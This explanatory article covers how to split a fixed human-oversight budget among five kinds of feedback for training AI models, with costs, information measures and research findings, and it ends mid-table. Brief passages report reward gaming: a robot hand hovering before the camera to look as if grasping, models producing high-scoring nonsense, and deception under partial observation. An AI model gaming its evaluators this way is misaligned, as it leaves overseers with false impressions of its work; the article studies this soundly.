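# Choosing which kind of human feedback to buy under a fixed oversight budget

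## The five kinds of feedback and what a budget buys

In machine learning, human feedback is information from people about how an AI system should behave, or how well it has behaved, in a form that a training program can use. Developers of large language models collect it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text but not to follow instructions reliably. Robotics researchers collect it for goals that nobody can write as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, its modern form by training simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between short video clips.

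A person can supervise a model by choosing between two clips, showing it what to do, correcting what it did, marking the step that went wrong, or writing down what is wrong and why. All of these draw on the same oversight budget, the fixed amount of human time or money available for supervising a model on a task. Some kinds of feedback are quick to give but provide little information, while others are slower and more informative. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) list this tradeoff between richness and efficiency as a fundamental limit of the method, one they do not expect better engineering to remove.

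### One calculation, five responses

Suppose a developer wants a model to do school arithmetic. A school is taking 132 pupils and 12 teachers to a museum. A coach seats 48 and costs $360. Tickets are $8 for a pupil and $14 for a teacher, with 10% off for large groups, and the pupils split the whole bill. What does each pupil pay? The model answers:

1. People: 132 + 12 = 144
2. Coaches: 144 ÷ 48 = 3
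3. Coach cost: 3 × 360 = 1,080
4. Pupil tickets: 132 × 8 = 1,056
5. Teacher tickets: 12 × 14 = 168
6. All tickets: 1,056 + 168 = 1,124
7. Discount: 10% of 1,124 = 112.40
8. Tickets after discount: 1,011.60
9. Total: 1,080 + 1,011.60 = 2,091.60
10. Per pupil: 2,091.60 ÷ 132 = $15.85

Line six should read 1,224. The four lines below it are sound arithmetic on a bad number, and the right answer is $16.53.

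For a **demonstration**, a labeler sees only the question and writes her own answer, which here is ten lines ending in $16.53. She doesn't know that the model goes wrong at line six, so her answer doesn't specifically address that mistake.

A **correction** is the model's attempt, edited by a labeler. She reads the attempt, finds the fault and fixes it, along with anything that depends on it. If line six is wrong and lines seven to ten build on it, she has to redo all five. With a robot, she makes the correction by briefly taking the controls.

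She could also click on line six as soon as she finds the fault there, and stop. This is a **step-level flag**, which marks a part as wrong (or good) without repairing it, so the developer receives only a line number. The developer's instructions have to say whether lines seven to ten also count as wrong, or some labelers will mark one line and others five.

In a **pairwise comparison**, the labeler sees the question and two attempts, the one above and another that reaches $16.53. She picks the second. The learner receives only her choice, which doesn't show where the other attempt failed. Often both attempts are bad, and she must still choose one. The second attempt might instead have added the tickets correctly but forgotten the discount, ending at $17.45. Lambert points out in his online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the winner in preference data is often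 just the better of the attempts shown.

A **critique** is a written statement of what is wrong or right with an output and why. Here it might read: "Line six is 100 too low; 1,056 + 168 makes 1,224. The method is fine, so just carry the new figure down." Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, that some reinforcement-learning researchers use the word for a bare good-or-bad score. A written critique takes longer to produce than a score but contains much more information.

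### How each kind trains a model

Demonstrations work by imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, which roboticists call behavioral cloning, the training program adjusts the model to make the demonstrated answer more probable. For a question *x* and a demonstrated answer *y*, it minimizes

$$-\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

averaged over all the demonstrations, where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model produces exactly that answer. Every word of the answer counts alike, so copying the phrase "coach cost" matters as much as getting line six right. OpenAI's InstructGPT models began this way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the demonstration set covered about 13,000 prompts, and a separate set of human rankings covered 33,000.

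Comparisons contain no text that a person wrote for the model to copy. Developers therefore usually fit a reward model, a second model that learns from human feedback to score outputs. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

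The predicted chance that a person will choose the higher-scoring option depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero means an even chance, a gap of one means 73%, and a gap of three means 95%. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo points predicting who will win. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

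Reinforcement learning then trains the original model to produce answers with high scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted too far from its starting point, and this became normal practice. The penalty guards against over-optimization, in which scores keep rising while true quality falls. Casper and colleagues report that without it, language models often produce nonsense that scores well.

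Preference fine-tuning means training a model to favor the outputs people chose. One popular version, Direct Preference Optimization, does this without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one and measures both against a frozen copy of the starting model.

Step-level flags can also train a scorer, but it scores individual lines instead of whole answers. Given the question and the work so far, it predicts whether a person would mark the latest line as wrong. In the museum problem, lines one to five get good scores and line six gets a bad one. This makes it easier to work out which part of a long output led to its result, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

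A correction can serve as a demonstration, or a reward model can learn to prefer the corrected text to the original. In robotics, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) compares the human's behavior with the robot behavior it replaced. It also builds comparisons among the robot's own moves just before the takeover, because the timing of the takeover is also informative.

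Critiques must be converted into another form before these training methods can use them. The crudest conversion, which Metz and colleagues give as an example, is a sentiment classifier that turns a comment into −1, 0 or +1. This discards any line number, correct sum or reason the comment gave. Two other methods keep more. A model can use the critique to rewrite its answer, and the revision then serves as a demonstration or as the preferred answer in a comparison pair. Or the developer can turn the critique into a grading instruction, such as "recompute every sum in the working", for a judge model to apply to thousands of other answers. Learning a reward model directly from free text is harder, which Casper and colleagues attribute to imprecise wording and cultural differences in language use.

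### Reading, judging and writing

The cost of one item of feedback has three parts:

$$c = c_{\text{read}} + c_{\text{judge}} + c_{\text{write}}$$

Reading cost is the time a person needs to understand the task and the output before giving any feedback. Judging is the time to reach a verdict, and writing is the time to produce whatever the labeler hands over. On the museum problem the work divides like this:

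| Kind | Reading | Judging | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The question | None | Ten lines |
| Correction | The question and one answer | Find the fault | Five lines |
| Step-level flag | The question and one answer | Find the fault | One click |
| Pairwise comparison | The question and two answers | Decide which is better | One click |
| Critique | The question and one answer | Find the fault and its cause | Two or three sentences |

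For three of the five kinds of feedback, the labeler does the same reading and nearly the same searching. They differ in what she does afterwards. A comparison requires the least writing but the most reading.

Evaluators need some time to understand what they are judging, however short it is. Christiano and colleagues noticed this with video clips. People spent a while working out what was happening in very short clips, while the time they spent on longer ones grew roughly in line with the clip's length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which time still grew in line with length.

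Once a labeler has done the reading, it makes sense to ask her for more than one judgment. Suppose the museum question takes 30 seconds to read, each answer takes 40, and each choice takes 10 (these numbers are invented but plausible). A single comparison then takes two minutes. Four answers make six pairs, so comparing each pair separately would take 12 minutes. If one labeler reads the question and all four answers once, she can make all six choices in just over four minutes.

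Ziegler and colleagues gave this reason for asking people to pick the best of four outputs. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. Thirty-six comparisons on one prompt are less informative than 36 comparisons on 36 prompts. They all concern one question and one person's reading of it, and some follow from others, since a labeler who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled such comparisons into one dataset, a single pass made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones. They had to process all the comparisons from a prompt together.

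Asking the same labeler for a second kind of feedback on an answer also saves time. A labeler who has just rejected the answer that ends in $15.85 probably already knows that the error is in line six. Clicking on that line takes them another second or two, while someone who hasn't read the answer would need a minute or more to find the error.

### Published prices

The published cost of a single comparison varies by a factor of about two hundred. In 2017, contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to choose between clips one or two seconds long. About 5,000 choices took five hours, which comes to about $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each. For text, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports $0.10 to $0.70 and between ten seconds and five minutes of work per pair. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) arrives at $1.30 to $1.55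 per preference sample by dividing the crowdworker pay that another group reported in 2022 by the number of samples collected. These projects differ both in pay and in how much material people had to review for each choice.

Demonstration prices overlap with that range. *OpenCUA* (2025) recorded people carrying out 22,000 computer tasks, at roughly ten an hour, for about $20,000, or about 91 cents per demonstration and $9 an hour. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) gives a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per written example. A short demonstration can therefore cost less than a comparison of two long conversations, so anyone who budgets on the assumption that comparisons are cheap should first check how long the outputs are.

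Two datasets from related work help establish hourly rates, though neither paid for feedback on a model's output, such as corrections, step-level flags or critiques. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports £9 an hour for labeling TikTok comments as hateful or not, and 8.3 US cents per label. *MRMR* (2025), a set of expert-level questions, paid a base rate of $7 an hour. Annotating a question took ten minutes on average and validating it took four, so validation cost about 40% as much as annotation.

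Synthetic preference pairs, which models both write and label, are a cheaper alternative to human feedback. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that each pair costs one to two cents. At every budget where they tried both sources, on helpfulness and on summarization, the synthetic pairs did at least as well as the human ones. An AI judge scored the results, though it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. Human hours therefore seem better spent on tasks where a model's judgment isn't good enough.

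### The allocation problem

Number the five kinds from 1 to 5. Let *n*ᵢ be the quantity bought of kind *i*, *c*ᵢ the cost of one item, *B* the oversight budget, and *Q* the quality of the model that comes out of training. The problem is to choose the quantities so as to

$$\max_{n_1,\dots,n_5 \,\ge\, 0} \; Q(n_1,\dots,n_5) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{5} c_i\, n_i \le B$$

Published work mostly considers a two-way split of the budget. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, give a fraction *r* of the budget to demonstrations and the rest to the reinforcement-learning stage, and look for every *r* that keeps the model within a set tolerance of the best result. They leave computing costs out of *B*, which is reasonable because, for models of one to eight billion parameters, they estimate that compute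 costs a few hundredths of a cent or less per training example, against $0.50 to $1.00 for a person's work on it. Raghavendra and colleagues apply the economics of consumer choice to the same problem, treating the developer as a shopper who divides a fixed income between two goods.

The basic rule is to spend each hour on the kind of feedback with the highest marginal yield, which is the improvement in the trained model from one more hour of that kind, given what has already been bought. (A related measure is how much an answer can reduce uncertainty about what people want.) Suppose the last hour of demonstrations raised the model's accuracy by 0.2 points and one more hour of comparisons would raise it by 0.5. Moving that hour from demonstrations to comparisons gains 0.3 points for no extra money. Each further move gains less, because comparisons become plentiful and demonstrations scarce,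 and the gain reaches zero when every kind being bought has the same marginal yield per hour. A kind whose first hour would yield less than that should get nothing.

The argument assumes that each extra hour of feedback brings slightly less improvement than the one before, which can be badly wrong early on. Banerjee and colleagues used human preference data to train the model Qwen-2.5-7B to summarize. Before training, its summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time. After 230 samples, which cost about $300, they won only 20% of the time. The model needed around 6,000 samples, or $7,800, to recover to its starting level, and 10,000 to reach 52%. A developer who bought feedback an hour at a time and watched the results would have stopped after the early drop.

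The kinds of feedback also affect one another's value. Raghavendra and colleagues found that preference fine-tuning applied directly to a pretrained model did little to improve its mathematics, partly because the model had not yet learned to work step by step. Spending less than a tenth of the budget on demonstrations first improved results by 15 to 20% on tests such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The value of a comparison therefore depends on how many demonstrations came before it, so *Q* is not a sum of five separate curves.

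Getting the split exactly right may matter less than this suggests. Wang and colleagues found that on most tasks, 55 to 75% of the range of possible splits kept at least 90% of the best performance. That threshold is loose, since a model that could have scored 80% would pass with 72%, and the main experiments tried only five ratios. Still, the result suggests that performance changes little across a broad middle range of splits and drops sharply near the extremes. A developer can get much of the benefit by avoiding those extremes, and rules for choosing the next purchase can start from that.

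### Hard to demonstrate, hard to judge

Costs do not stay put as tasks get harder, and two different things can make a task hard.

A task is hard to demonstrate when people cannot produce a good output themselves, or can do so only at great expense. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks where people can recognize the right behavior but cannot perform it. Their best-known example is a one-legged simulated robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Controlling its joints by hand through a backflip would be very hard, but anyone can see whether it landed upright. On a task like this, the cost of writing a demonstration or a correction rises sharply, while the cost of a comparison stays the same.

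A task is hard to judge when people cannot reliably tell a good output from a bad one. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. They also describe a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, because the labelers saw only flat images in which it appeared to be grasping. More comparisons of the same images would have reinforced this behavior. On such tasks, comparisons, flags and critiques lose value, either because checking takes far longer or because the verdicts are wrong.

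According to Lambert, a core intuition of the field is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This holds for backflips, but only weakly for the museum problem, where the surest way to check the ten lines is to redo the ten sums. The case for buying comparisons or critiques instead of demonstrations depends on how much cheaper judging is than doing, which has to be measured for each task.

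## How much an answer of each kind can tell the learner

A developer needs to know how much information the learner gets from an item of feedback, as well as how much time the item takes. This information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If a question has *N* equally likely answers, the answer carries log₂ *N* bits, which is two bits for four possible answers and four bits for sixteen.

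### Counting bits

A pairwise comparison has two possible answers and so carries at most one bit. Mistakes reduce this. If labelers pick the wrong output a fraction *e* of the time, at random, each choice carries

$$1 - H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits, where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is (here, whether the labeler has slipped). With 10% of choices wrong, a comparison carries 0.53 bits. With a quarter wrong it carries 0.19, so a developer needs at least five such comparisons to learn as much as one reliable labeler could convey in a single click.

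A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairwise comparisons, but the information in them overlaps. Nine outputs have only 362,880 possible orders, so the ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of the 36 bits that 36 separate comparisons could carry.

Suppose a labeler reads a 15-line solution and marks the first wrong line, or reports that there is none. This step-level flag has 16 possible values, so it carries up to four bits, reaching four only when all 16 are equally likely. It requires reading one solution, while a comparison requires reading two. If half the solutions are correct, the flag carries about three bits on average, and if nine in ten are correct, it carries 0.9. Flags on randomly chosen solutions therefore become less informative as the model improves.

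A written demonstration can carry far more information than a comparison. The supervised fine-tuning loss, computed with base-two logarithms, measures in bits how improbable an answer was under the model. If the model gave each word of a 500-word answer a one-in-sixteen chance, the answer carries four bits per word, or 2,000 bits in total. Most of those bits concern wording, such as "buses" where the model would have written "coaches". *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes the same gap in robotics, where a demonstration shows what a person did at every moment and a comparison gives only her verdict on two whole movements.

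*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) argues that a right-or-wrong score can be easier to learn from than a demonstration, even though it carries less information. The score gives at most one bit per attempt, but that bit is entirely about quality. When the model samples many attempts at the same question, the features that affect the score correlate with it, and the rest average out. A demonstration doesn't mark which of its details matter, so the model has to learn the phrasing along with the method. The paper offers this as a hypothesis about why supervised fine-tuning does worse when training can change only a handful of the model's parameters.

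Corrections and critiques fall somewhere in between. The labeler who corrects the museum answer rewrites five lines, but four of them follow by arithmetic once line six reads 1,224, so her edit contains little more than a line number and one figure. Her critique gives both and adds that the method is fine. A correction or critique contains far fewer bits than a demonstration, but a larger share of them concerns the mistake.

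### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Raw counts can't rank the five kinds of feedback because they mix what the person wants with how she happened to express it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common scale that treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody listed the options. A labeler who clicks on one of two outputs chooses from two options, while one who writes an answer implicitly chooses it over every other answer she could have written.

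Let *C* be the set of options and *r* the reward, meaning the score that the person's own wishes would give to any behavior. A grounding function ψ translates each option into the behavior it stands for. The probability that she picks option *c* is

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here β, the rationality parameter, measures how reliably her feedback follows what she wants. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. The Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons is the special case with two options and β = 1, where a gap of one gives a 73% chance of picking the better option. The same gap gives 52% at β = 0.1 and 95% at β = 3.

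Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for choosing this formula over others. The economist Herbert Simon held that people satisfice, meaning they settle for something good enough. If we assume only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount, this formula gives the least committal distribution that fits. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

The five kinds differ in their option sets:

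| Kind | Options the person chose from | What her choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every answer she could have written | This answer is better than all the others |
| Correction | Every edit she could have made | This edit gives a better result than the others |
| Step-level flag | Every line or passage, and "none" | This part is the one at fault (or the best one) |
| Pairwise comparison | The two outputs shown | This output is better than the other |
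| Critique | Every comment she could have made | Outputs that fit this comment are better, on average, than outputs that fit another |

Step-level flags appear in the 2020 paper only as a proposal, in which a person picks out the best stretch of a robot's movement. The proposal needs some adjustment to cover a flag on the first wrong line, because the labeler is looking for the earliest fault and may find none.

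The learner treats a demonstration as a choice from all possible answers, but this is a guess, because nobody recorded which answers the demonstrator could have produced. If a better answer was beyond her ability, the learner wrongly infers that she didn't want it.

Critiques are the hardest kind of feedback to fit into this scheme. Jeon and colleagues cover language through instructions such as "Avoid the rug", which stands for all the routes that stay off the rug. Treating an instruction as a choice also captures what people leave unsaid. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but anyone who wanted that would have said so. The museum critique can be treated the same way, as standing for the answers that keep the method and change line six. "Too wordy" is harder because it leaves the acceptable length unclear. The formula's denominator also sums over every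 comment the labeler might have made, and nobody can list them all.

A more basic difficulty is that the formula counts only information about what the person wants. The labeler's comment that "1,056 + 168 makes 1,224" is a fact about arithmetic, and the developer already knew that she wanted the right bill, so the formula gives the comment a value of zero, even though a model that adds badly could learn something from it. The same goes for a demonstration of how to do something difficult. Every result below that measures feedback by what it reveals about the reward will therefore undercount the kinds that also teach a skill.

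Using one formula for all kinds of feedback lets a learner combine answers by multiplying their probabilities. This assumes that the answers are independent once the reward is fixed, which isn't true when people choose which kind to give. For example, someone who switches a robot off when she could have nudged it implies that a nudge wasn't enough.

### Expected information gain

With a probability for every possible answer, the learner can work out what a question is worth before anyone answers it. It starts with a belief, a probability for each reward the person might have. Each answer updates the belief. The expected information gain is the average drop in the entropy of the belief, which also equals

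$$H(c) - H(c \mid r)$$

The first term is how unpredictable the person's answer is to the learner now. The second is how unpredictable it would remain if the learner knew her reward. A question is worth asking when the learner can't predict the answer now but could if it knew her reward.

Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to a person caring more about a robot's speed and to her caring more about its smoothness. It shows her one fast, jerky clip and one slow, smooth clip. If she always picks the clip that suits her preference, the learner gains one bit. If she does so three times in four, it gains 0.19 bits, as before. If the two clips are equally fast and smooth, her answer is random regardless of her preference, so the learner can't predict it but gains nothing from it.

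Dividing the information gained from a question by the time it takes gives the gain per hour. Jeon and colleagues note that time is easy to include, but they left it out of their own test, which compared demonstrations and comparisons in simulated 25-by-25 grids. The unknown reward depended on the colors of the squares, and the simulated person made no mistakes. In each of ten rounds, the learner asked the question expected to rule out the most possible rewards. Demonstrations ruled out many at first and then very few, while comparisons ruled them out more slowly but continued to do so. With access to both, the learner made smaller errors on new grids than with demonstrations alone and narrowed the possibilities in fewer rounds than with comparisons alone.

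### A few answers and unlimited answers

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the geometry behind this pattern under two assumptions. The first is that the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of features the learner can already measure, and only the weights are unknown. The second is that the person makes no mistakes, which corresponds to an infinite β. Each answer then rules out some weightings for certain, and the smaller the remaining set, the more the learner has learned from the feedback.

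Take summaries of an article, scored from 0 to 10 on accuracy and on brevity. The person's true reward is three times accuracy plus twice brevity. The learner knows the scores but not the weights. For this article, only five summaries are possible:

| Summary | Accuracy | Brevity | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 37 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 34 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 15 |

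Doubling both weights would not change any of her choices, so only their ratio and signs matter. Each possible reward can therefore be treated as a direction on a compass, and the learner starts with all 360 degrees still possible.

When asked for a demonstration, she writes B, which implies that B is at least as good as each of the other four. B is at least as good as A only if brevity counts at least a fifth as much as accuracy, and at least as good as C only if brevity counts no more than accuracy. The weight on brevity must then be between 0.2 and 1 times the weight on accuracy, and the comparisons with D and E don't narrow this range. The possible directions of the weight vector now span 34 of 360 degrees.

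A single comparison always leaves 180 degrees. The five summaries make ten pairs, and comparing five of those pairs, drawn at random, leaves 32 degrees on average. In this example, one demonstration tells the learner about as much as five comparisons.

But a second demonstration would add nothing here, because she would write B again, while more comparisons can still add information. She picks C over A, which shows that brevity counts for at least half as much as accuracy. No demonstration could have revealed this, since she prefers B to both. All ten comparisons together put the ratio of brevity's weight to accuracy's between 0.5 and 1, leaving a range of 18 degrees.

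Larian and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis on a small grid with white and gray cells. With five randomly drawn items of each kind of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, in which a person halts the robot partway. With unlimited items, comparisons left the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. The proof uses the same reasoning as the summary example. Unlimited comparisons include everything a perfect demonstration implies, because each implication is a fact about some pair of options, and they also rank the options that aren't the best against one another.

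The reversal is a theorem about unlimited data, and it didn't occur at any budget the researchers tried. When they raised the number of items from one to twenty, demonstrations stayed ahead throughout, and comparisons came close only from about fifteen. The first demonstration did most of the narrowing, so it took fifteen or more comparisons to do roughly what one demonstration did. In that grid, comparisons would therefore be the better buy only if a demonstration cost about fifteen times as much as a comparison.

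Two modeling choices also affect the ranking. First, the advantage of comparisons over corrections comes from pairs with different starting points. For a language model, that would mean comparing answers to different questions, but developers normally compare answers to the same question. With that restriction, the proven advantage disappears. Second, the study treats a correction as a comparison between the robot's version and the edited one, which gives one constraint. Each correction would have ruled out more if the study had treated the edit as the best of all possible edits, as Jeon and colleagues do.

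Stops are the closest feedback in the study to a step-level flag, since they mark the point where something is about to go wrong. They came last in both rankings. But in a second set of simulated grids, which contained lava, stops did better than comparisons when the program drew its questions at random. Randomly chosen pairs of routes rarely differed in whether they touched the lava, so most comparisons were uninformative, while stops clustered just before the lava.

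### When people make mistakes

People make errors in their answers, which can change which kind of feedback is most informative. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) computed the information gain of the best available demonstration, comparison and stop at different values of β, the simulated person's rationality level, which they kept the same for all three kinds. Demonstrations were most informative when the person was reliable, and comparisons were most informative when she was unreliable.

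The same amount of noise hurts some kinds of feedback more than others, and Ghosal and colleagues use a toy example to explain why. Suppose a person can show the learner any of a large number of options. A few are extreme enough to reveal her priorities, and the rest are middling options that many different people might have picked. When β is low, a demonstrator often picks a middling option because there are so many of them. A comparison can be limited to two extreme options, so even a careless choice between them is informative. But the learner has to guess which priority to ask about. If there are many, it will usually ask about one that doesn't matter to this person, whereas a good demonstrator shows the one that does. In the toy example, the two effects balance at a β of about 1.

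The common advice to start with demonstrations and refine with comparisons is weaker when a task is hard to demonstrate. Jeon and colleagues' grid experiments supported that order, but their simulated person was perfect. Bıyık notes that real demonstrators fall short for reasons such as awkward remote controls and robots with too many joints to steer at once. On a task like that, β is low for demonstrations but may still be high for comparisons, in which case a demonstration costs more than a comparison and reveals less.

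The learner also needs an estimate of how reliable people are (β), and overestimating it is the worse mistake. Suppose a person mistakenly picks an option whose reward is one lower than the alternative's, and that under a rival reward function it would be one higher. After this answer, a learner that assumes β = 1 favors the rival over the true reward function by 2.7 to 1, which a few more answers can undo. A learner that assumes β = 5 favors the rival by 148 to 1. Underestimating β slows learning, but it did much less harm in the simulations.

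Many studies set β to 1. Ghosal and colleagues instead gave people a known goal, asked for feedback on it, and fitted β to the answers. In their simulations, 20 such items per kind of feedback were enough to fit β. Fitting β also helped with people whose errors were systematic. For a simulated demonstrator who was both short-sighted and fixated on extreme moments, the learner's loss fell from 0.37 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is no better than acting at random. It didn't help with overoptimistic demonstrators, because the formula couldn't describe their behavior well at any β.

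In a test with seven people, each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. The controls for demonstrating were deliberately hard to use. Fitting β improved what the learner got from the demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, which people had answered almost perfectly. A study of seven people on a colored grid is weak evidence, and this one left out the time each kind of feedback takes. Still, a few dozen calibration items cost little compared with thousands of labels, and they show which kind of feedback people are good at giving.

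### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

The measures so far track what the learner knows about the reward. Information yield can also mean how much the trained model improves, and the two can differ. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested this in ten simulated environments, six with walking, swimming or running robots, one with a robot arm and three with cars on a road. A program generated 10,000 items of each of six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of how good a certain type of situation and action is, and comparisons of two such descriptions. For each kind, the researchers trained a reward model and then trained a new agent on its scores.

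The two descriptive kinds generally produced the best agents, with exceptions such as the swimming robot, which did best with demonstrations. Another kind of feedback often matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice. When the researchers added noise, reward models trained on descriptions lost little accuracy, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more. A moderate amount of noise sometimes improved the final agent, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that it kept the reward model from giving too much weight to pairs in which both options were almost equally good.

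How closely a reward model matched the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the agent performed. Reward models built from demonstrations and corrections matched it worst. Yet agents controlling the humanoid robot came close to expert performance even with poorly matching reward models, while agents controlling the four-legged "ant" were mediocre even though their reward models matched well. A developer who picks the kind of feedback that leaves the least uncertainty about the reward may therefore not get the best agent.

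The success of descriptions offers only tentative support for written critiques, because a program generated the descriptions. It sorted every recorded situation and action into 10,000 clusters and looked up the average true reward of each. Each description thus summed up many moments and came with an exact score, which no labeler could supply, and the researchers acknowledge that collecting such feedback from people would be difficult. They also compared equal numbers of items without accounting for the effort a person would need to produce them. The result does suggest that statements about *types* of behavior can give the learner more information than verdicts on single examples, if people can make them accurately.

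Combining the kinds of feedback by averaging all six reward models worked as well as the best single kind for one running robot. For a two-legged walker, it worked no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse.

### What more of the same cannot settle

Some uncertainty about the true reward remains however much feedback of one kind a developer buys, because several rewards fit even unlimited data equally well. Researchers call this partial identifiability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a simple example. If two rewards lead an expert to behave identically, the learner cannot tell them apart from any number of her demonstrations. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) represents a data source as a function *f* that turns the true reward *R*\* into data. The learner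 can end up with any reward *R* for which *f*(*R*) = *f*(*R*\*).

In the summary example, demonstrations could never show whether A or C was better. Ten perfect comparisons could, but they still left every ratio between 0.5 and 1 possible, because all of those ratios put the five summaries in the same order. An imperfect labeler could narrow the range further. A perfect labeler's choices reveal only which summary is better, but if an imperfect one makes each choice many times, the proportions also show by how much. The table of feedback types in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) lists a bare preference as an inequality and a known choice probability as an equation. Two such equations, one for A against B and one for B against C, would fix the ratio, provided that the labeler's errors follow the formula.

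Ambiguity is more dangerous when people can't see everything that happened, as with the robot hand that hovered between the object and the camera. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes what comparisons can reveal when a person judges an output by what she believes probably happened. Any change to the reward that averages out to zero over those beliefs leaves all her choices the same. In one constructed case, so many different rewards fit her choices that the learner can settle on any action as the best, including the worst one. More comparisons from the same viewpoint don't help, because she would answer them the same way under any of those rewards.

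A different kind of feedback or different material does help. Lazzati and Metelli define a feasible set for each item of feedback, containing the rewards that fit it. The learner keeps only the rewards that appear in every set, so a new kind of feedback can exclude rewards that the old kind never could. Larian and colleagues prove that if an environment never makes the person trade off certain features, even unlimited feedback in that environment leaves the relative weight of those features undetermined. Among 200 small grid layouts they drew at random, some narrowed the possible rewards to a small range, while others left a wide one. In larger tests, a program that carefully chose its environments and then its questions learned a reward that worked almost perfectly in environments it had never used, while the same number of questions drawn at random did not produce such a reward. For a language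 model, this is an argument for spreading a budget across more prompts before collecting more judgments on each.

Ambiguity about the reward isn't worth paying to remove if every remaining reward leads to the same behavior, because the learner can pick any of them. Lazzati and Metelli measure other ambiguity by how much it could make the learner lose. For each decision the learner could make, they find the largest loss under any reward still in the feasible set, and they choose the decision for which that loss is smallest. After the ten comparisons, choosing among the original five summaries carries no risk, since B wins under every remaining ratio. A second article has two possible summaries, F with 8 for accuracy and 2 for brevity, and G with 5 and 6. If accuracy has a weight of 3, brevity could have any weight from 1.5 to 3, so either summary could be better by up to three points. Repeating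 the old comparisons would not reduce that risk, but a single reliable comparison of F with G would remove it.

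## Demonstrations against pairwise comparisons

Most research on dividing an oversight budget concerns demonstrations and pairwise comparisons. To compare the two fairly, a study must have the same people do both tasks on the same material and record how long each task takes.

In an influential early paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. When a model was trained on comparisons, people preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated reference summaries. But the people who wrote the posts had also written the reference summaries, for their own purposes and often badly, while trained labelers had made the comparisons. The gap might therefore show that models learn more from comparisons than from demonstrations,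 or only that these demonstrations were poor.

### The same labelers, timed at both jobs

OpenAI ran a better test a year later, as part of a project on summarizing novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a model to summarize short passages, then to summarize groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. They tested the two kinds of feedback only on passages from the opening part of each book. A summary could be at most 128 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), or roughly 100 words. The same trained labelers wrote demonstrations and made comparisons, and the researchers estimated the minutes each job took:

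| Job | Reading the passage | Writing or comparing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| One comparison by itself | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| One of three comparisons on the same passage | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 expected, 1.8 measured |

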